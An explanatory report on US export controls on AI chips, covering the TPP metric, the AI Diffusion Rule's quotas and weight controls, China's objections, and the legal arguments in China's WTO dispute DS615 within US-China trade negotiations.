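# Chinese objections to US AI chip export controls and the AI Diffusion Rule, and their place in US-China trade negotiations

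## US chip export controls and the trade talks: the background

Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. In October 2022 the United States used them to restrict sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence chips and the machines that make them. Later rules have mostly widened the restrictions, though some have loosened them. China has objected throughout. It filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization in December 2022, its ministries protest against new rules as they appear, and it restricts exports of materials that American industry needs. Since 2025 the two governments have also negotiated over the controls in their tariff talks.

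### The chips and who makes them

Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first used to draw images for computer games, can do many of these multiplications at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the de facto standard for training and running models. Developers need large numbers of them. In June 2025, Colossus, the computing complex of Elon Musk's company xAI, held 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank IFP that warned against such sales.

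Very few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs the GPUs that most developers use. Its American rival AMD has caught up on some measures of speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues judge the gains too small to threaten Nvidia's position, partly because so much AI software depends on Nvidia's programming tools. Nvidia has no chip factories, so TSMC, in Taiwan, makes its leading chips. South Korean companies supply much of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.

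China makes its own AI chips, the best known being Huawei's Ascend series, but not enough of them. In December 2025, IFP estimated that Chinese output of AI chips would equal 1 to 4 percent of American output that year and 1 or 2 percent in 2026. IFP assumed that the United States and its allies would keep restricting exports of chipmaking machines. The shortage is therefore partly a result of the controls, and it makes it hard for Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia to buy domestic chips instead.

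### The American justification

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, set out the security case for the policy in the rule that began it, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS wrote that China's military was using advanced computing to make faster and more accurate decisions, plan its logistics, and run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and electronic warfare, and that Chinese weapons designers were using it to improve their calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also cited AI surveillance tools that track citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

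Those claims concern soldiers, weapons laboratories and police. To justify controls on every buyer in China, BIS also cited "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between the defence industry and civilian research and business. BIS argued that under this policy sellers can no longer tell which goods will end up in military use, so controls that depend on the seller's knowledge become ineffective and the licence requirement has to depend on the country. The strength of this argument depends on how often chips actually pass from civilian to military hands, and the rule gives less evidence of that. Its specific examples are organisations that BIS had already blacklisted, such as four with links to supercomputers that it believed served nuclear weapons work. These examples show that the military uses exist but provide little evidence about ordinary internet companies.

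A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought AI models into the argument explicitly. It said that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wants them in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. It also cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the controls, under which national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. This is much broader than keeping chips out of missile programmes. If leadership is itself a matter of security, a measure that slows a rival's industry can count as a security measure even without a military connection. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), an overview for members of Congress, lists both aims, slowing China's military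 and intelligence capabilities and preserving the American lead in chips and AI.

BIS has always maintained that it restricts only the most advanced technology and tries not to interfere unduly with commerce. When it announced its November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) said the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security.

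### How a control works

For each export control, BIS describes a class of goods by technical features, names the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence, and states how officials will treat applications. Its chip rules often refer to "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Most applications under the 2022 rule faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse unless the applicant gave them strong reason to do otherwise. The milder policy is case-by-case review, in which officials presume neither approval nor denial. Moving a chip from one policy to the other can open or close a market even though the licence requirement stays the same. BIS moved Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

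BIS also restricts exports to specific foreign organisations through its Entity List. Those listed can receive controlled US items only under licence, because BIS considers them involved, or likely to become involved, in activities against US security or foreign policy interests. By mid-2024 the list held roughly 715 Chinese organisations. Unlisted subsidiaries and partners could still buy the items. BIS tried to close part of this gap in September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. A business could still escape the restrictions if its listed owner sold it outright. When Huawei sold its Honor business in 2020, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

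Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. The rule covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The foreign direct product rule reaches furthest. If a company in Shanghai designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan, the chip never has to enter the United States. But TSMC's production lines contain American machines and chip engineers use American design software, so the rule treats the chip as a direct product of US technology, and TSMC needs a BIS licence to ship it. BIS applied the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020 and wrote two new versions in October 2022, one for advanced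 computing and one for supercomputers. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reports that BIS widened the rule again in December 2024, when it also restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies to the Entity List. Because practically every advanced chip is designed or made with American software or tools, the rule lets Washington restrict sales between companies that are not American.

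BIS usually issues its chip controls as "interim final" rules, which it can enforce before the period for public comment has ended. *Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, gives the bureau's reason, which is that advance notice would let buyers stockpile. When companies complained about the lack of warning, BIS replied in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire the equipment they needed. Beijing can therefore learn of a major restriction only days before it takes effect, or on the same day, even in the middle of a negotiation.

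### Measuring chips: total processing performance

The chip rules need a number that separates a data-centre processor from a games console, and BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The formula multiplies by bit length because a chip works faster on shorter numbers. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic typically doubles the speed and halves the bit length, so the product stays the same. If a chip supports several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP. It ignores the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

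Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. The H100's TPP is about 6.7 times the H20's.

Nvidia designed the H20 to score below the export control thresholds. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of its restricted chips but had a connection speed of 400. In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection test with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a chip now falls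 into the upper tier of control at 4,800 TPP, or at 1,600 if its density is high enough. A lower tier begins at 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and the H20's TPP is 32 below that threshold.

Dividing a data centre's TPP limit by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips allowed. The November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP corresponds to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or about 5,070 H20s.

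TPP is a rough measure of a chip's usefulness to an AI developer. It leaves out memory, which often determines how fast a finished model can answer its users, and IFP notes that the H20 is highly competitive on price for some work of that kind. TPP also overstates the advantage of the newest chips. Nvidia's B300 scores about 56,000, roughly 3.5 times the H200's score, because of 4-bit arithmetic that few developers were using for training in late 2025. At 8 bits, the B300 scores about 2.3 times as high as the H200. BIS has partly addressed the omission of memory, first by controlling high-bandwidth memory itself and then, in January 2026, by adding a limit on memory speed to the one on TPP.

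### The main rules since 2022

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts" since 2022 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The table shows the main steps, including those that BIS later suspended or withdrew.

| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
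| October 2023 | Closed the gap that the A800 and H800 had used, and covered Chinese companies' branches abroad |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, widened the foreign direct product rule and listed 140 more companies |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and warned against using Huawei's Ascend chips |
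| September 2025 | Issued the affiliates rule, now under suspension until January 10, 2027 |
| January 2026 | Moved the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Issued the remote-access rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

### What the Chinese ministries allege

Most of China's objections come from two ministries. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) states China's position on trade measures and runs China's own export controls, so it can retaliate as well as protest. The Foreign Ministry makes the same complaints in more political terms when it answers questions at its regular press briefings. Both ministries repeat a small set of phrases, each of which expresses a different allegation.

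China accuses the United States of "overstretching national security", meaning that it uses security as a pretext for economic restrictions. The dispute is about how broadly to define national security. The charge leaves room for states to control weapons technology, and China justifies its own export controls on security grounds. China's best evidence is US references to technological leadership, and the strongest reply is the list of military uses in the 2022 rule.

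China uses the term "long-arm jurisdiction" for US rules that bind companies and trade outside the United States. The term accurately describes the Taiwanese example above. The two governments dispute whether a country may attach conditions to its technology that still apply when a foreign factory uses it, and that also cover the factory's products. The US government says that it may, and that a company that dislikes the conditions can do without the technology, though a maker of advanced chips hardly can.

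When the ministries speak of "containment" or "suppression", they mean that the United States wants to hold back China's development itself, whatever the chips are for. No single rule could prove or refute this claim about motive. When they say that Washington "politicises" or "weaponises" trade and technology, they make a similar charge, that it has turned decisions that belong to companies and markets into instruments of foreign policy.

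The complaint that the controls disrupt global supply chains is easier to check because it concerns their effects, and some Americans share the worry. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's fear that the controls would damage American industry and leave a gap for foreign products, including Chinese ones. BIS replied that it shared concerns about unilateral controls that put US companies at a disadvantage. Chinese statements often end with a promise to take "necessary measures" to defend the country's rights and interests, and China has the means to act on that promise. The Congressional Research Service describes Chinese restrictions on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, and antitrust action against US chip companies, as retaliation and pressure over the US controls.

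### Who negotiates

The trade talks run on two levels. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the working rounds, regularly joined by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Li Chenggang, the senior trade negotiator at China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). They held five rounds in 2025, in Geneva (May), London (June), Stockholm (July), Madrid (September) and Kuala Lumpur (October). At the presidential level, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, which the two sides have since extended to January 10, 2027. The two presidents also held summits in Beijing and Washington in 2026.

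Earlier US administrations rejected Chinese attempts to bargain over export controls. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials objected when the second Trump administration began to treat the controls as negotiable. Responsibility for the controls has also become less separate from responsibility for the trade talks. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but its press release on the remote-access rule says that the Treasury, which is Bessent's department, and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

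To Beijing, Washington's willingness to relax a control in return for a trade concession suggests that the control was never about security. But a government may give up a real security measure to gain something it needs more, such as rare earth magnets, which are used in weapons as well as cars. Whether a particular bargain supports the Chinese charge depends on what the United States gave up and what it got in return.

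## China's complaint to the World Trade Organization, 2022

On December 12, 2022, two months after BIS issued its first rule on AI chips, China requested consultations with the United States at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main treaties on world trade. Such a request opens a formal dispute. If talks do not settle it within 60 days, the complaining government may ask for a panel, usually of three trade experts, to rule on the case. China has not requested a panel in this dispute (DS615). Even so, its filings are the fullest legal statement of its objections, because a WTO complaint, unlike a ministry's press statement, must cite the treaty articles it relies on.

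### What China attacked

China's request, published in Spanish as the WTO's *Estados Unidos* (2022), challenges the October 2022 rule, the 2018 statute behind it and the US export regulations in general. It objects to the licence requirements for advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking machines. It also objects to the foreign direct product rules, including a stricter version for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, and to the end-use controls, which require a licence for even an ordinary item if the seller knows that a Chinese factory will use it to make advanced chips. Other provisions apply to individual Americans, so a US engineer needs a licence to service a machine in such a factory even if US export controls don't cover the machine.

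China alleges that the controls are meant to weaken its technological development and preserve an American lead. As evidence, it cites the statute's clause on leadership and a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, then National Security Adviser. Sullivan said that a relative advantage in advanced logic and memory chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. These quotations are good evidence that Washington meant to hold back a whole industry, but weaker evidence that the security reasons were a pretext, since a government that feared AI weapons would also want a large lead in the chips they depend on.

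In the request, China counts about 2,800 items on the US control list, against about 1,800 under international regimes such as the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. By that count, the United States controls about 1,000 items that no international regime covers. China adds that traders, including foreign ones, may have to go through as many as 29 steps to work out their duties under the regulations. These figures cover US export controls as a whole, and China does not say how many of the 1,000 items concern chips. The gap shows that the United States acts alone in many cases, but this is more a political point than a legal one, because no WTO article limits a member to controls that other countries have agreed on.

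### The revisions of 2023 and 2025

China revised the request on February 10, 2023, and added to it on September 19, 2023, and January 10, 2025. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) describes all three changes as general expansions of the original grievances. The United States answered the February revision with almost the same letter it had sent in January 2023.

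The first request never mentioned the treaty's exception for national security, a serious omission because the United States was certain to use it as a defence. By September 2023 China had argued that the controls went beyond what the exception allows, because the United States was using the exception to preserve its economic and technological "leadership". China also suggested that BIS had broken US administrative procedure law by denying traders a proper chance to comment.

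China added to its complaint in January 2025, after the US controls of December 2024. It pointed out that BIS now applied a presumption of approval to some licence applications for other countries, and that it required licences for companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Both facts help to show discrimination. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule a few days later. MOFCOM said in 2025 that this rule also broke multilateral trade rules, but Jaffe lists no further filing.

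### Discrimination and export restrictions

China's two main claims rest on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on goods. Under Article I:1, the most-favoured-nation rule, a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country must give it to like goods bound for every other member. The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell an advanced chip to Shanghai but not to sell the same chip to Berlin, so the breach looks clear. Jaffe adds that China does not have to show that BIS refused a particular sale. GATT protects the conditions of competition, and the presumption of denial allows China to challenge the policy itself.

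Jaffe, however, found no case in which a panel had ruled on security-based export controls under Article I. Western governments coordinated such controls from 1949 through a committee known as COCOM, and a larger group has done so since 1996 under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Jaffe thinks this long practice gives the controls a presumption of legitimacy. He also notes that the United States, the European Union and Japan did not use Article I when they challenged China's limits on rare earth exports in an earlier case. That omission is weak evidence, because those limits applied to foreign buyers in general rather than to buyers from one country.

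More case law supports the claim under Article XI:1. The article lets members tax exports but forbids them to restrict exports through quotas, "export licences or other measures". In 1988 a panel found that Japan had broken it by taking up to three months to issue export licences for semiconductors. In a 1999 case about Indian imports, another panel held that any discretionary licensing system is by its nature a restriction. A BIS licence requirement with a presumption of denial is much more restrictive than a three-month wait.

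The United States could answer that the drafters meant licences that share out a quota, which BIS licences do not do. It could also cite a case that China lost over its raw material exports. The panel accepted that a licence may implement a measure that another GATT article permits, including the security article, provided that it adds no further restriction. On that reading, the Article XI claim cannot be decided before the security defence. Jaffe calls the precedents "dizzyingly contradictory". One piece of WTO guidance favours China, however. Since 2012 members have had to report all their quantitative restrictions and give a legal justification for each, which implies that security controls are restrictions that need a justification. Jaffe knows of no US report on the chip rules, and China has not complained about the omission.

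### Procedure, investment, patents and services

Article X requires members to publish their trade rules promptly and administer them uniformly, impartially and reasonably. China's evidence on publication is Nvidia's report to the US securities regulator on August 26, 2022 that the government had imposed a new licence requirement on certain chips for China, effective immediately. BIS did not publish its rule until October, so for about six weeks at least one company had to obey a restriction that its competitors and customers could not read. Washington could reply that Article X covers only rules of general application, not an instruction to a single company.

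China cites the voting rules for the Entity List as evidence that the United States does not administer its controls impartially. A committee of US government departments adds an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it. A department that loses a vote can appeal within the government, but the listed organisation cannot. Jaffe leaves the Article X claims aside because they depend heavily on facts. Even if China won them, the United States could comply by changing its procedures and keep every chip control in place.

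The other three claims rest on separate WTO agreements:

- **TRIMs**, on investment measures related to trade. Article 2 forbids any such measure that breaches GATT Article XI, so this claim will probably succeed or fail with the one on export restrictions.
- **TRIPS**, on intellectual property. Article 28 gives patent owners the right to sell and license their patents, and China says that the controls prevent them from doing so.
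- **GATS**, on services. Article VI requires reasonable, objective and impartial regulation, with a prompt way to have decisions reviewed. China directs this claim at the rules on what Americans may do for Chinese chip factories.

None of the seven claims is about long-arm jurisdiction as such, although China complains of it throughout the request. China has used much stronger language in WTO meetings. Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, quotes its charge that the United States "bullies other members to violate the WTO rules" through the foreign direct product rule. But the articles China cites concern discrimination, restrictions and procedure, and none forbids a member from attaching conditions to its technology abroad. Jaffe leaves that question to later research.

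### The US position that security is not reviewable

Within days, Adam Hodge, a spokesman for the US Trade Representative's office, said that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security issues, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). In its formal answer of January 12, 2023, the United States accepted consultations but called such issues "political matters not susceptible to review" by WTO dispute settlement. In a letter letting Taiwan join the talks, the US ambassador to the WTO, Pagán (2023), repeated this reservation and noted Taiwan's 26 percent share of world semiconductor revenue. Russia also asked to join, but the United States refused because of the invasion of Ukraine.

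The American position rests on GATT Article XXI(b), the security exception. Nothing in the treaty prevents a member from taking action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided that the action falls under one of three subparagraphs:

- (i) nuclear materials;
- (ii) traffic in arms, and traffic in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
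- (iii) action in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

The United States argues that the words "it considers" leave the judgment entirely to the member. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, the United States conceded that a panel has jurisdiction over such a case, but said the panel has no legal criteria for judging a state's view of its own security. Ukraine objected that this would let the accused government decide the case against it.

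A 1949 dispute gives the United States some support. Czechoslovakia challenged American export licensing that discriminated against Eastern Europe. A US official had said that the regulations covered goods that would add to "military potential", and Czechoslovakia answered that practically everything could be part of a country's potential for war. China's charge of overstretching is much the same argument. Czechoslovakia lost by 17 votes to 1, casting the only vote in its favor. The other governments declined to examine whether the licensing broke Article I and treated the security exception as a sufficient answer.

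### How panels have read the exception since 2019

A panel first ruled on Article XXI in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. After annexing Crimea, Russia had blocked road and rail shipments from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia cited the 1949 vote to argue that the panel had no power to review these restrictions, and the United States largely agreed. China took part as a third party and said that panels could review such measures, though with "extreme caution".

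The panel held that a state decides what its essential security interests are and what it must do to protect them, as long as it acts in good faith and the measure is plausibly connected to those interests. But a panel determines whether the facts fit one of the subparagraphs. Russia won because its armed conflict with Ukraine was an emergency under subparagraph (iii).

Saudi Arabia lost part of a similar case in 2020. It had refused to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari network's programmes, citing the danger of terrorism and extremism. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia had a security interest and that an emergency existed, but saw no plausible way that tolerating the piracy protected anyone from terrorism. It excused other measures that had kept Qataris from defending their rights in Saudi Arabia.

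World Trade Organization panels ruled against the United States in two cases in December 2022. Three days before China filed its complaint about chips, a panel ruled against the 2018 US tariffs on steel and aluminium, in a case that China had helped to bring. Another panel ruled against the US requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". It defined an emergency as a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states, and found that US concerns about human rights in Hong Kong did not amount to one.

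### Applying the test to AI chips

A panel in DS615 would probably begin with the claims under Articles I and XI. The *Russia* panel considered the security exception first, but every later panel has first examined whether the measure broke a rule. China would therefore probably get findings on discrimination and export restrictions even if the United States relied only on Article XXI.

Next the panel would look for an essential security interest. Jaffe expects no difficulty here, since no panel has ever rejected a state's description of its own interests. The United States can cite military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and repression in China. He also thinks the United States would show a plausible link between those interests and the controls, because keeping advanced chips from Chinese buyers limits what the Chinese military can obtain. The quotations about leadership that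 China included in its request would do little to weaken the US case at this stage, because the panel would be asking whether the controls plausibly protect security, and a government can have a commercial motive as well.

The American defence is weakest on subparagraph (iii). The United States failed to prove an emergency in both of its recent cases, and the steel panel held that general concerns about military supply were not enough. An emergency would be even harder to prove with China, because the two presidents hold summits and have extended a trade truce, so relations are not obviously near a breakdown.

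Jaffe therefore advises the United States to rely on subparagraph (ii), which covers supplies for a military establishment and requires no emergency. No panel has yet applied it. He borrows a test from the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, who would ask how likely the goods are to reach a military, how militarily sensitive they are, and whether the country invoking the exception faces military tension. On the first point, Jaffe cites a January 2024 Reuters report that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls.

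That evidence shows that the Chinese military wants the chips and sometimes gets them, but it does not settle whether a rule covering every buyer in China fits the exception, which covers trade carried on "for the purpose of" supplying a military. A sale to a video platform has another purpose. The United States would have to argue, as BIS did in 2022, that sellers can no longer tell which goods will end up in military use. If a panel accepted this argument, nearly all trade in advanced chips could qualify, but if it looked at sales one by one, many of the controls would fail.

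Jaffe concludes that the legality of the controls is a "surprisingly close call". The texts of Articles I and XI favour China, as do the recent rulings on what counts as an emergency. The long acceptance of export controls, the 1949 vote and the wording of subparagraph (ii) favour the United States.

Kim's *Chip Security*, a 2025 article on American chip subsidies, is more pessimistic about security defences. Kim reads panel rulings as confining the exception to war or a complete severance of diplomatic, trade and political relations. On that reading, the CHIPS Act, which provides about $53 billion for the American chip industry, would fail the test, even though Kim finds a persuasive case that the law serves national security. The export controls would also fail under subparagraph (iii). The two measures differ under subparagraph (ii), however, because an export ban can stop goods from reaching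 a foreign army and a subsidy to a factory in Arizona does not. Kim's conclusion is therefore convincing for subsidies, but it does not defeat the best American argument for the chip controls.

### Why there is no panel, and what China gains

The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists DS615 as "Pending". There is no panel because China has not requested one. The United States could block a first request, as it did with Brazil's in November 2026, but not a second, because the WTO then sets up the panel unless all members agree not to.

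China has good reason to expect little from a ruling. Either side may appeal a panel report, and the WTO cannot adopt the report while the appeal is open. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States blocks all appointments. In November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, saying that the Appellate Body had invented rights and obligations that are not in the treaties. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States is not one of them. It could therefore block a ruling in China's favor by appealing, as a law firm pointed out in the National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* in the week after China filed.

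In the steel case, the United States had just rejected the ruling and said that the tariffs would stay, which showed China how little a victory could achieve. Even with a working Appellate Body, the WTO could not have ordered BIS to issue a licence. It can at most authorise a winning complainant to retaliate through trade, and China restricts exports of important minerals to the United States without WTO authorisation.

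The complaint nevertheless took little effort to file. In *China Launches WTO Dispute over US Chip Export Controls* (Feng and Scott 2022), Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security called it "mostly a symbolic move" and one of the few that Beijing had. The complaint gives China a formal record that it can update after each new rule, and a basis for raising the subject in Geneva. In April 2023, China asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to notify the WTO of their alleged agreement to restrict chip exports (Taipei Times 2023). That request was aimed at governments that, unlike Washington, might worry about being accused of breaking trade rules.

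China may also prefer not to get a ruling. If a panel ruled that AI chips are military supplies under subparagraph (ii), China's charge that the US overstretches national security would lose much of its legal force. A Chinese victory would also hurt China, because it would narrow an exception that China may need for its own export controls. While the case is in consultations, Beijing can keep calling the US rules illegal without testing the claim. But the claim becomes less convincing each year it goes untested, especially since China does litigate other disputes. On January 17, 2025, a week after its last addition to DS615, it requested a panel against Türkiye over restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles, according to the document list of Taiwan's WTO Center. That panel reported in July 2026, and the two governments have since delayed the report's adoption while they seek a settlement.

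A government can also offer to withdraw a pending case in exchange for concessions. South Korea complained to the WTO in 2019 about Japanese controls on chipmaking chemicals. In March 2023 it withdrew the complaint, before any ruling, as Japan agreed to lift the controls. China could make Washington a similar offer. But its case, DS615, was still pending after the 2025 trade talks and the Busan truce, even though the two governments had suspended other measures against each other.

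## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and what China objected to in it

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, three days after China last added to its WTO complaint and a week before President Joe Biden left office. The rule extended BIS's licensing of AI chips to the whole world and gave exporters until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so everything that governments and companies said about the effects of its quotas is a prediction that cannot be checked.

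The rule mainly restricted sales to countries other than China. Chinese buyers already needed a licence that officials would normally refuse, and BIS wrote that it was not changing the strict rules for China and other embargoed countries. China still protested on the day the rule was published. It had practical reasons to, because Chinese companies were getting advanced chips and computing power through the countries the rule newly covered.

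### Allies, quota countries and embargoed countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) requires a licence for the most powerful class of AI chips, whatever their destination. It then relaxes this requirement according to where the buyer is located and where its ultimate parent company is headquartered.

The rule placed the fewest restrictions on buyers in 18 allied countries: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). A company based in one of them could buy chips without a licence if it signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips on to companies from elsewhere, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. BIS said it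 had chosen places whose governments had acted against diversion (the resale or smuggling of chips to buyers who could not lawfully get them directly). It also wanted places where companies would use advanced AI to further security interests shared with the United States.

The presumption of denial stayed in place for Macau and 23 countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Covington's list of these countries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti and the Central African Republic. A company with a parent in any of these places was treated the same way wherever it operated, so a Chinese-owned data centre in Germany could not use the German exception.

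All other countries, about 120 of them, could buy chips up to a quota. These included Singapore, Israel, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and several NATO members, such as Poland and Portugal.

### The quotas in numbers of chips

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), and each quota country could receive licensed chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 through 2027. Since one H100 has a TPP of 15,832, that equals about 49,900 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832), or about a third of the 150,000 in xAI's Colossus complex in June 2025. Officials would presume approval until a country reached its quota and refuse applications after that. The default quota was the same for every country, so India's was no larger than Malta's. A government could get its quota raised, at most to double, by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips.

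Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. Under this exemption, a buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, equal to 1,699 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. The buyer had to certify that it had stayed within the limit, and the exporter had to notify BIS once its shipments passed 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Distributors could not use the exemption.

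For larger purchases, a company could apply to become a "validated end user", which meant US officials vetted it and its security arrangements in advance. BIS offered two versions. A national authorisation let a company build data centres in one country, up to a limit that rose each quarter until 2027. A universal authorisation, open only to companies from the United States and the allied countries, let a company build anywhere outside the embargoed countries. The holder had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American holders also had to keep at least half in the United States.

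| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| Country quota for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country quota after government assurances | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| One nationally validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

A country could therefore host far more chips than its quota, because chips held by validated companies did not count against it. A single validated company could eventually hold more than six times the quota, and a country could host several such companies. But Covington notes that the security guidelines barred these companies from training the most advanced models outside the United States and the allied countries without BIS's agreement, and that some applicants would have to wait for an agreement between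 the two governments. BIS also set the company limits so that each company would stay about 12 months behind the cluster size BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

### The control on model weights

BIS also put AI model weights under export control. No US government agency had controlled AI models before, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until a model gives useful answers. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's consent and can more easily remove its safeguards. BIS argued that a single theft would let the thief send copies anywhere.

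BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish them, if training had taken 10^26 or more computing operations. That many operations would take 10,000 H100s about 58 days at their full rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at full speed throughout. Licence applications for destinations outside the allied countries faced a presumption of denial, though companies from the United States and those countries could store their own models elsewhere if they met security conditions. BIS exempted open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open one, and it placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet.

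A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. A Chinese company that trained a closed model of this size in a rented data centre in Malaysia would need a US licence to transfer the weights to China, and BIS would presumably refuse.

### What changed for Chinese companies

BIS justified worldwide licensing partly by pointing to reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. Its November 2023 rule on companies with Chinese parents had already made that route illegal without a licence, but an exporter could still ship to a locally owned company in Malaysia without one. If a Chinese buyer used a Malaysian firm as a front, no US official would review the order unless someone became suspicious.

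Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an order from the same firm for 5,000 H100s would have required a licence application with a purchase order attached, or validated status. BIS would have known where the chips were going and could have set conditions on the sale. But under the small-order exemption, ten front companies with no visible connection could each have bought 1,699 H100s a year, almost 17,000 in total, by signing false certificates. The rule would have made large-scale smuggling more laborious and easier to detect, without preventing it.

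The restrictions on renting computing power were narrower. Data centres in allied countries had to promise not to rent companies from elsewhere enough computing power to train a model covered by the weights control. BIS also warned American cloud providers to ask questions before training such a model for a foreign-owned customer. Chinese companies could still rent American chips for smaller models, or for models whose weights they intended to publish. When BIS issued the remote-access rule in November 2026, it was still describing data centres in third countries as a way around its restrictions.

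The quotas might also have helped China's chipmakers. A country that had used up its allocation of American chips could have turned to Huawei, whose chips did not count towards any quota. Huawei may not have gained much in the short term, because it could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. It could have gained more over several years, since customers who adopt a chip also adopt its software and tend to stay with it.

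The rule threatened Chinese companies' existing access to American chips, much of which depended on gaps in earlier controls, but it also improved the export prospects of Chinese chipmakers. The two ministries protested the restrictions and did not mention the possible benefit.

### Long-arm jurisdiction over third countries

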